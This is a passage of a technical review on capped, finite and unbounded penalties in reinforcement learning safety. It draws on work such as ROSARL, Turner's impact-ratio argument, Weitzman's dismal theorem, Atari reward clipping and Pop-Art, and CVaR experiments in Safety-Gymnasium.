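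In return, the temperature gives the policy a safety margin, which a penalty alone does not. In one of the paper's experiments, a pendulum earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle its motor could not hold. It received a penalty of 90 if it fell past 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures held it closer to upright and withstood more random disturbance in testing. Higher temperatures also made a simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500 more robust, but it moved more slowly and in some cases learned to stand still.

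The KL penalty on language models works in much the same way. With a penalty weight of β, deducting p from the reward of a harmful answer divides its odds by e^(p/β). If β = 0.1 and p = 1, a harmful answer that the reference model gives once in 100 times will appear about once in two million times, provided its reward before the deduction is no higher than that of other answers. A modest finite penalty can therefore be very effective against harms that the reward model recognises.

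### Setting the penalty automatically

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, extend the idea to random worlds by changing the definition of safety. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of failure from any starting point. Let D be the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy. Then a riskier policy can add at most D times the range of rewards per step to the task reward. It also raises the probability of failure by at least C, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to that probability. (The minimum has to leave out pairs of equally safe policies, which would make C zero.) So the riskier policy loses if the penalty is above

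D × (highest reward − lowest reward) / C.

If the most a system can gain is 10 and the smallest difference in risk is 1 percentage point, the formula gives 1,000, the break-even point in the gamble above. If some option reduces the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the penalty has to exceed 100,000. For a car that can choose any speed, the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty is guaranteed to be enough. Probably no one would want a car that gave up any amount of speed for even a tiny reduction in risk.

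The formula from Nangue Tasse and colleagues gives a sufficient penalty, but not necessarily the smallest one. They state that every penalty below their threshold leads to unsafe policies, but this is contradicted by their own test with four states, where they left D out of the formula and the smaller penalty still produced safe policies.

Since C and D are hard to measure, their algorithm instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the system has estimated for any state so far. The penalty therefore adapts to the size of the rewards, which is the main requirement for a finite penalty.

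They first tested it in a grid with lava, where a random action replaced the system's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the small ones led to unsafe policies and the large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the algorithm learned a larger penalty. They then simulated a robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, an ordinary learner and two methods that limit cost all earned high rewards but kept a relatively high failure rate. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary learner greatly reduced failures but also lowered rewards. Part of the improvement may be due to the ordinary learner's fixed penalty of 1 for a collision being too low. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*,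 present the same rule as an addition to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune.

The method applies the same penalty to every failure, but its inventors acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby, and they suggest scaling the penalty by severity. A penalty can vary with severity and still be finite. For example, if the penalty is 10 for a vase and 100,000 for a baby, a system that must hit one of them will hit the vase.

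### The ratio of catastrophic to reasonable impact

How much worse than ordinary behaviour does a catastrophe have to score? Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, derives an answer for a system that maximises

u − I/R,

where u is a plan's utility, between 0 and 1, I is its impact, and R sets how much impact the system will accept for a unit of utility. When R is tiny, the system picks a plan with the least possible impact. As R rises, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another once R exceeds the difference in impact divided by the difference in utility.

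Compared with a plan that has no impact, a catastrophe can gain at most 1 in utility. If every catastrophe has an impact of at least I_cat, none can become the best plan until R reaches I_cat. Suppose that reasonable plans have an impact of at most I_ok, and that the best of them has g more utility than the worst. One of them is then the best plan by the time R reaches I_ok/g, unless a catastrophe comes first. The range between the two values of R is a factor of

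g × I_cat / I_ok.

With catastrophes at least ten times as impactful as reasonable plans and g = 0.3, the factor is 3. Turner's refined formula raises it to 4.5 if the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4. A designer who starts with a very small R and multiplies it by less than this factor each time will reach a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one. This partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the next small adjustment might lead to disaster. Turner suggests starting R at the impact of making one paperclip.

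The argument needs only a lower bound on the ratio, so the impact of a catastrophe can be bounded. Capping every plan's impact at ten times the reasonable level would preserve the guarantee, but a cap too close to the reasonable level would eliminate it. Under relative reachability, breaking one vase scores 0.5 and the maximum score is 1. If a reasonable plan has to break one vase, the ratio is at most 2 and the factor for g = 0.3 is 0.6, which guarantees nothing.

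In the comments, Donald Hobson objected that the system might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. Rescaling utility into that range would not help on its own, because if the best conceivable plan scores 1 and all reasonable plans score about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, g is practically zero. For the bound to help, reasonable plans must achieve a fair fraction of the utility that the best plan could.

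The ratio also has to account for the probability of catastrophe. If the cap is ten times the reasonable level, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe adds only a tenth of the reasonable level to a plan's expected impact. For such a plan to score ten times worse than a reasonable one, the catastrophe would have to score a thousand times worse.

### When the expected penalty is infinite

Finite penalties can be sufficient, but with heavy enough tails they may be the only ones that work at all. For a deviation with a Pareto tail of index a, the density is a · t^(−a−1) for t of at least 1, and the expected value of a penalty d^k is

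E[d^k] = integral from 1 to infinity of a · t^(k−a−1) dt = a/(a − k) if k < a, and infinite otherwise.

With a tail index of 1.5, the expected penalty is 3 for k = 1, 5 for k = 1.2 and 15 for k = 1.4. It is infinite for any k of 1.5 or more.

CVaR averages the losses themselves, which corresponds to k = 1. When the index a is above 1, CVaR equals the VaR multiplied by a/(a − 1).

| Tail index | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
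|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite |

If a dangerous policy and a much safer one both have an infinite expected penalty, the penalty can't be used to rank them. Suppose one policy causes a disaster in 1 in 100 episodes and another in 1 in a million, and disaster size has a tail index of 0.9 for both. The expected linear penalty and CVaR are then infinite for both policies. With a cap of 1,000, the average penalty per disaster is about 11, so the first policy scores 0.11 and the second 0.000011. The capped scores rank the policies correctly and differ by a factor of 10,000, the same as the disaster rates.

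Training uses sample averages, which are always finite even if the expected penalty is infinite, but these averages don't reliably show which policy is safer. If two policies have each had a few disasters, the one with the higher average penalty is probably the one that happened to have the single largest disaster.

### The window of usable exponents

A penalty has to outgrow the reward to stop a system from expanding without limit, so k cannot be too small either. Let a system choose its scale s, such as the size of its trades or the number of machines it runs. Its reward grows like s^m, and its deviation is s times a random factor with tail index a. The expected penalty is s^k · a/(a − k), so the exponent has to satisfy

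m < k < a.

| Tail index a | Reward grows like s | Reward grows like √s | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 0.85 | none | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.85 |

The last row uses the index that Chen and Wang report for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. If the reward is proportional to scale, the window is empty whenever the index is 1 or less. Changing the shape of the penalty doesn't help, because any penalty that grows faster than a linear reward has an infinite average at those index values.

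Even inside the window, the best scale depends heavily on the exponent k. With a linear reward, a tail index of 1.5 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best scale is about 1.3 billion for k = 1.05, 13 for k = 1.2 and 0.16 for k = 1.4. Near the lower end of the window, the penalty hardly restrains the system, and near the upper end, it forbids almost everything. A designer would need to know the tail index and the growth of the reward accurately, and tail indices are hard to estimate because they depend on the rarest data.

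A capped penalty is not sufficient even when the window is empty. The cap keeps the average finite, but a reward that grows with scale will still outweigh the penalty. The designer also has to bound something else, such as the reward or the scale. Bounding the reward reopens the window, as the last column shows. With a hard limit on the scale, the penalty no longer needs to outgrow anything.

If an unbounded penalty has a finite average only because physical deviations have a maximum size, M, then the value assumed for M determines that average, just as an explicit cap would. For example, with a quadratic penalty and an index of 1.5, deviations up to M contribute 3(√M − 1) to the average, which is 27 for M = 100 and about 3,000 for M = 1,000,000.

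### The dismal theorem

Climate economists debated the same problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about the structure of the world gives catastrophes fat tails, even after people learn from the available data. Economists call his central result the dismal theorem.

The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. In a common model, if consumption falls to e^(−x) of its present level, an extra unit becomes e^(ηx) times as valuable, where η measures risk aversion. If x is Gaussian with a known variance, the average of e^(ηx) is finite. But people must estimate the variance from limited data, and averaging over that uncertainty turns the Gaussian into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The average is then infinite, as entropic risk is for any heavy-tailed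 loss. More data thins the tail, but it remains a power law. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman concluded that in practice, fat-tailed uncertainty can outweigh discounting.

A made-up example shows where the infinity comes from. Let η be 2 and the chance of a fall greater than x be (10x)^(−10).

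| x | Consumption left | Chance of a larger fall | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 2 billionths | 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 1 ten-trillionth | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 19 |

The product is negligible until consumption has fallen to a few billionths of its present level. At that level, nobody would be alive to consume anything, and no data could support such a small probability. If the value of an extra unit of consumption stopped rising at x = 10, all larger falls together would add at most 5 × 10⁻¹².

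Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In the example, the infinity disappears if the value of an extra unit has a ceiling or the power law stops at some point. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

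Nordhaus's objection is a good argument against an infinite value, but the conclusion can still depend on where the ceiling is set. With a thicker tail of (10x)^(−3), the product is about 0.18 when consumption falls to 0.7 per cent of its present level and about 485 when it falls to 0.005 per cent. Both would be catastrophes beyond anything in recorded history, yet an analyst who stopped at the first would reach a very different conclusion from one who stopped at the second. The designer of a capped safety penalty faces the same problem. Comparing policies under several caps shows how much the choice of cap matters. If the ranking changes, the designer has to decide how bad the worst outcome is.

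### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Unbounded penalties can also cause problems when every expected penalty is finite. For any probability above zero, some harm is large enough to outweigh everything else. Under a linear penalty, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a deviation of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, so a system would cause a deviation of 900 for certain to avoid that risk. But nobody can tell from data whether a probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, and at one in a quadrillion the added penalty would be only 1. Anyone who could persuade the system that a vast disaster was slightly more likely could also control what it did.

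A cap keeps very unlikely events from dominating the expected penalty, because no event can add more than its probability times the cap. The height of the cap therefore determines which probabilities are too small to matter.

That threshold should depend on how often the system acts. If an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring in each answer, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would produce it about once every three years. Its designers would need a cap well above a trillion for the event to outweigh a deviation of 1 in every answer. A much lower cap would do for a machine that makes a few thousand decisions in its lifetime.

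## Experiments with capped and uncapped costs

A cap can change the optimum, which is the policy with the best score, and it can change whether and how fast training finds that policy. The arguments for and against saturation mostly concern the optimum, but engineers usually add caps to help learning. A final score reflects both effects.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

In 2015, a system called DQN learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. To make this possible, its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. No reward in Pong is larger than 1, but eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. Larger rewards produce larger learning steps, so without clipping, settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another.

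Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping also changes the goal. In most games nearly all rewards are larger than 1, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping, so two pellets are worth more than a 1,600-point ghost. If a safety cost were clipped in the same way, an agent would be penalised more for two scratches than for one crash.

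DQN also clipped the errors in its predictions of future reward. This can help learning by limiting how far one outcome can move a prediction, as Huber loss does, but the predictions are then no longer averages. Suppose an action brings a penalty of 1,000 with a probability of one in 1,000 and no penalty otherwise. The average penalty is 1, but if errors are clipped at 1, the prediction settles at about 0.001. Clipping the errors can therefore hide a rare disaster even when the penalty itself has no cap.

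Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, Pop-Art, rescales rewards instead of clipping them. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on

(value − μ) / σ.

Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The rescaling is linear, so it preserves differences in size. It also limits the effect of a single outcome, because no rescaled value can exceed √((1 − β)/β), where β is the rate at which the running averages change. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

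A small experiment tested this with a network that had to output numbers up to 1,023, except on every thousandth example, where the correct output was 65,535. Over 50 repetitions, ordinary training worked best with a small step size, which limited the effect of the large examples but meant the network learned very little between them. Pop-Art could use a step size ten times as large and had much lower errors. However, the large value always came with the same distinctive input, which makes it easier to learn than an accident that happens at random.

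Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games. Across the middle 95 per cent of games, typical gradient sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping in 32 games, and the median difference in score was close to zero, but behaviour in individual games changed a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more points in the long run. The uncapped reward may have led to a short-sighted strategy because both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead.

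Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent to play all 57 games. They added Pop-Art to IMPALA, a system that learns from many games in parallel, and tuned the settings with populations of 24 training runs. The table shows the median score across games, where 0 per cent matches random play and 100 per cent matches a human player. "Human starts" means that games begin from positions taken from human play.

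| Agent | Clipped, random starts | Unclipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Unclipped, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% | 101.5% | 93.7% |

The paper's text gives 110 per cent with clipping and 101 per cent without, but the 101 per cent figure matches neither unclipped entry in the paper's table. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing in at least half of the games. The failure was in learning rather than in the uncapped objective, since the agent reached roughly human level on the same objective with Pop-Art.

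Clipping can still be the better choice. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent for each game, with eight seeds per game. Clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art did much better in a few games, such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies. They suggest that scoring often is a good goal in many Atari games. On 28 simulated control tasks, an agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive parts did better than one with the usual Atari settings. But this result provides little evidence about caps, because all rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

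The Atari results show that large, uncapped values can stop a system from learning, and that rescaling can often fix this without a cap. They are weaker evidence about safety costs. Large values in Atari are mostly gains, so clipping them is more like capping the reward than capping the penalty. These values also occur often enough for the agent to learn from them, and a median score across games doesn't measure the worst outcomes.

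Pop-Art itself could handle rare catastrophes poorly. If ordinary outcomes vary by about 1 and β = 0.0003, the value in both of Hessel's papers, a single outcome of −1,000,000 raises σ to about 17,000. Ordinary outcomes then have almost no effect on learning, and σ takes about 65,000 updates to return to near 1.

### A bounded barrier for a humanoid robot

A barrier makes the penalty infinite at a limit. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) replaced such a barrier with a bounded penalty. They trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk smoothly, with limits on joint speed, acceleration and torque, and on how quickly its commands change.

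Let c be one of these quantities as a share of its limit, so that c = 1 at the limit. The penalty starts at c = 0.7, and u = (c − 0.7)/0.3 measures how much of the remaining margin the robot has used up. The two penalties are

log barrier: −log(1 − u), and bounded barrier: 1 − (1 − u)^κ,

where κ sets how quickly the bounded penalty rises. The table uses κ = 2, their main setting.

| Share of the limit, c | Log barrier | Slope of log barrier | Bounded barrier | Slope of bounded barrier |
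|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.7 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 0.97 | 2.3 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.997 | 4.6 | 333 | 0.9999 | 0.07 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0 |

The log barrier's gradient is steepest just before the limit, while the bounded barrier's is steepest where the margin begins and is zero at the limit.

The training method, DeCap, turns the bounded penalty into a probability that the episode ends at that step, in which case the robot would lose all its later reward. At the limit, this probability is 0.5 for the upper body and 0.25 for the lower body. Beyond the limit, it rises linearly and reaches 1 when the violation is as large as a running average of the worst recent violations. The penalty saturates at that point, since any larger violation also has a probability of 1.

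Panchal and colleagues state that the log barrier causes numerical instability and excessively large gradients near the limit, and that it needs extra mechanisms, such as adjustable limits, if training starts from a policy that breaks the limits. This is plausible because the barrier's slope goes to infinity at the limit and the logarithm is undefined beyond it, but they don't measure the instability. They trained their own version of a log-barrier method, N-IPO, with three seeds, and it produced a robot that could walk.

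In simulation, the robot exceeded its lower-body acceleration limit in 0.16 per cent of steps with DeCap and 3.22 per cent with N-IPO, with almost the same error in following speed commands. DeCap also sets separate limits for the upper and lower body, so the difference in violations may not be due only to the barriers.

A cleaner test removed the bounded barrier from DeCap and kept everything else, so the penalty started only at the limit. Average lower-body acceleration was 17.1 without the barrier and 14.1 with it. In the upper body, the average rate of change in commands was 0.83 without the barrier and 0.65 with it, a difference smaller than the reported standard deviations. This test is evidence for starting a penalty before the limit, but it can't show whether a bounded barrier is better than an infinite one, because both versions are bounded.

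With κ = 6, the penalty reaches 98 per cent of its pre-limit maximum halfway through the margin. The robot broke its limits even less often than with κ = 2, but its speed error rose from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second. Panchal and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the flat penalty, which is nearly the same deep inside the margin as at the limit. Starting the penalty at half the limit, with κ = 2, made training collapse, so bounding a penalty doesn't guarantee stable learning. They report how often the robot broke its limits but not the size of the largest violations, which a cap would be most likely to worsen.

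### Linear and quadratic penalties

*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports similar trouble with log barriers. The researchers compared three penalties applied to the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds its limit: a log barrier, a linear penalty, and their own method, EPO, which is linear for small violations and quadratic for large ones. They used four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with three seeds each.

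In the navigation tasks, training started from policies that exceeded the cost limit. The log barrier tended to make the policy too cautious and made it hard to bring the cost within the limit. The linear penalty reduced large violations slowly. EPO reduced them faster and earned more reward in the harder tasks. In two of the locomotion tasks, a method that adjusts the penalty weight during training earned more reward than EPO, but its costs swung widely above and below the limit.

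In one navigation task, combining the linear and quadratic penalties worked better than using either alone. The linear penalty pushes harder than the quadratic one when the rescaled violation is below 0.5, and less hard above that.

Gao and colleagues prove that the linear penalty alone has the right optimum once its weight is large enough, so the quadratic part mainly affects learning, by helping a policy that starts far from the limit return quickly. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare disasters, because the penalty applies to the average cost, which can stay low even when they occur.

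### Raising a flat penalty

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) tested whether a larger indicator penalty for collisions would keep a robot safe when a smaller one didn't. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target behind two pillars. It couldn't sense the pillars, but it could learn their usual positions by trial and error because these were the same in every episode. During training, each pillar had a radius of 30 mm and drifted by up to 15 mm to either side. Hao then tested the trained arms with pillars of up to 55 mm in radius.

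The basic reward deducted 0.2 for each step that the arm spent inside a pillar, plus a small amount for every step of the journey. Hao raised the collision penalty to 5 and then to 10. A different version kept the penalty at 0.2 and added a graded potential, which starts 80 mm from a pillar and increases towards its surface:

1.5 × ((80 − distance)/80)², with the distance in millimetres.

In the table, clearance is the smallest distance between the arm's tip and a pillar, and safe success is the share of episodes in which the arm reached the target without a collision.

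| Collision penalty | Graded potential | Seeds | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the penalty by 25 had almost no effect. Multiplying it by 50 helped somewhat, but with the widest pillars, only two of the ten arms succeeded safely at least half the time, while all 30 arms trained with the potential did.

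Most of this comes from a change in the optimal route. An indicator penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so once it is high enough to make contact suboptimal, raising it further does not favor a route further away. Each step adds to the total cost, so the best route runs close to the surface. The drift of the pillars does favor some clearance, because a higher penalty makes a chance collision worse, but only within about 15 mm. This may explain why the clearance rose to 17.3 mm and no further. The potential still adds about 1.16 per step at 9.6 mm and 0.24 at 47.9 mm, so moving away continues to reduce the penalty.

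The potential also saturates. It stays at 1.5 inside a pillar, so together with the collision penalty it deducts about 1.7 per step, far less than 5 or 10. The lower penalty produced the safer arm because it had a slope outside the pillar, where the arm could still choose a safer route. The experiment therefore shows only that raising a flat penalty is no substitute for a slope there, not that a penalty needs to grow without bound.

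The potential also sped up learning. With 30 mm pillars, the typical arm stopped colliding for good after 15,000 training steps with the potential and about 127,500 without it, though safe success ended up nearly the same. Longer training without the potential might have closed the remaining gap, but Hao expects the arm would still have stayed close to the surface. The potential kept the arm farther away, but it made paths 19 per cent longer, and doubling its weight prevented three of ten arms from learning to reach the target.

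In early runs, Hao tried ending the episode at the first collision, and the arm without the potential then collided in every training episode. The reward at most steps was negative, so an arm that hadn't yet learned to reach the target probably got a higher total reward by crashing early. Collisions in the main experiment therefore didn't end the episode, so they had milder consequences than a real collision would.

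### Telling the two effects apart

Other experiments have varied the size of a collision penalty. *OptLayer* (2017) reports that with a penalty of 20, a simulated robot never learned to avoid collisions, while a penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians navigated best with a penalty of about 0.05 and did worse with much higher or lower ones. In *The One RING* (2024), adding a penalty of 0.1 reduced a navigation robot's collision rate from 7.8 to 4.0 per cent. These penalties can't be compared directly because, as in ROSARL, their effect depends on their size relative to the reward.

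*Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) found that a robot hand learned to play with its fingertips with or without a penalty for pushing its fingers into the piano, but learned much faster with the penalty. *AutoCost* (2023) replaced an indicator cost with one that penalised an agent for every step towards the nearest hazard. With the new cost, one algorithm quickly learned to avoid all violations but earned less reward. Because the new cost applied even far from a hazard, it probably changed the optimum as well as the speed of learning.

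Capping the penalty's weight λ doesn't make the penalty itself saturate. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested maximum weights of 0.1, 5, 10 and 100 on the control of a building and a quadrotor. The average cost stayed above its limit with a maximum of 0.1 and settled at the limit with the higher maximums, although 100 slightly worsened performance on the building. As with the finite penalties for failure, the maximum only has to exceed a threshold.

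One way to separate the two effects is to train one policy with a cap and one without, then score both on the uncapped objective. If the policy trained with the cap scores higher, uncapped training failed to find the best policy for its own objective, as happened in Time Pilot. If the policy trained without the cap scores higher and causes less severe harm, the cap probably changed the optimum for the worse.

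Such direct comparisons are rare for safety costs. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) come close in *SteinGate*, which clips each episode's total cost at the limit before checking whether a policy is safe. With a limit of 25, episodes that cost 26 and 2,600 count the same in this check. They argue that whether a policy exceeds the limit matters more than by how much. They trained with six seeds and varied the cost limit, the number of samples and the model of safe behaviour, but report no version without clipping. One of their main measures, the share of episodes within the limit, would not change if the episodes over the limit cost a hundred times more.

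A useful test would need accidents that vary in severity and a policy that can replace many small accidents with a few large ones. It would also need many episodes, because if a policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Researchers could run the comparison on Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark by capping its graded hazard costs and changing nothing else.

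## Experiments that constrain average cost or tail cost

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a cost budget d and looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per episode is at most d. Most methods enforce the budget through a penalty with an adjustable weight. They maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

and after each round of training they replace the weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, with

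the larger of 0 and λ + η × (average cost − d),

where η is a small step size.

Neither formula depends on how the cost is spread across episodes. Suppose the budget is 25. One policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. Both average 10, which is 15 under budget, so λ falls by the same amount for both, even though the second policy's cost is four times the budget in 10% of its episodes. The method is in effect an uncapped linear penalty whose weight, λ, is adjusted automatically.

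A limit on the average cost also limits the tail cost, but only loosely. Since costs are never negative, the CVaR at α = 0.1 (the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes) can be at most ten times the overall average. A budget of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250, and guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 25 would require a budget of 2.5.

### Tails in Safety-Gymnasium

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how large tail costs get in practice. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, averaged the ten with the highest costs, and called the policy tail-safe if that average was within 25. The table covers five standard algorithms, all of which constrain average cost, on three tasks in which a robot must navigate among hazards.

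| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
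| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy was safe in the tail, and only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its average cost within the limit, though it earned very little reward. CPO is therefore the clear case of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. The other eight entries had average costs two to three and a half times the limit, so they mostly show algorithms failing to meet the average-cost constraint they already had.

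Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well:

- Feasibility gating predicts whether a violation lies ahead and pursues reward only where the prediction is favourable.
- Budget as state shows the policy how much of the budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts λ according to the tail of the ten latest training episodes.
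- A quantile-CVaR critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalises its upper end.

Across 38 runs, each with a single seed, tightening the constraint drove the return towards zero as the robots largely stopped doing the task. Their worst episodes still had high costs, with the CVaR staying above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. One possible reason is that a robot that stops inside a hazard adds to its cost at every remaining step. Tetteh and Fleming suggest another, that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty that discourages the danger also discourages the task.

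Results differed on locomotion tasks, where a robot earns reward for running and has a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalises a predicted CVaR with a fixed weight for each task. While collecting data, it also shifts actions towards ones that might bring more reward at less cost. The table shows results averaged over three seeds for the two tasks where the standard algorithms had the worst tail costs.

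| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: CVaR | Hopper: return | Hopper: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 581 | 517 | 18 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, average cost instead of CVaR | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC, no nudges | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| WCSAC (CVaR from a Gaussian model) | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |

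All three versions of OQ-SAC were tail-safe on every seed, including the one that penalises only average cost, so the tail measure does not explain their safety. SAC-Lagrangian, an ordinary Lagrangian method, also produced tail-safe policies with an internal budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, though Tetteh and Fleming tried this with only one seed. On these tasks, constraining average cost tightly enough removes nearly all violations, which leaves no tail to control. WCSAC, which targets the tail, failed on Hopper.

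Tetteh and Fleming argue that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah episode and still earned a high return. On PointButton1 only 7 per cent of its episodes were safe, and on PointGoal2 the safe ones earned almost nothing. But all the successes were on locomotion tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so other differences between them could explain the results.

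To separate these, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, again with one seed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. The policy trained with two hazards doesn't fit the trend. Its return was zero and it stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its CVaR was 116, so its six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177.

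All of these costs count the violation signals that are on at each step, and each signal is an indicator, like the speed cost in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark. An episode with a cost of 400 has many violating steps, whereas a violent crash that lasts a single step adds 1. The indicator removes severity before anyone computes an average or a CVaR. It also bounds the tail, because with one signal and 1,000 steps an episode's cost cannot exceed 1,000. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about long runs of violations but very little about how bad the worst violation is.

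### Training on a predicted tail

An ordinary critic predicts the average future cost of an action. To penalise CVaR, the critic has to predict a distribution, and it usually does so through quantiles. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give a typical recipe. For a quantile level τ, let e be the target cost minus the predicted cost, where the target is the cost of the current step plus the critic's discounted prediction for what follows. The critic minimises

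|τ − 1{e < 0}| × Huber loss of e,

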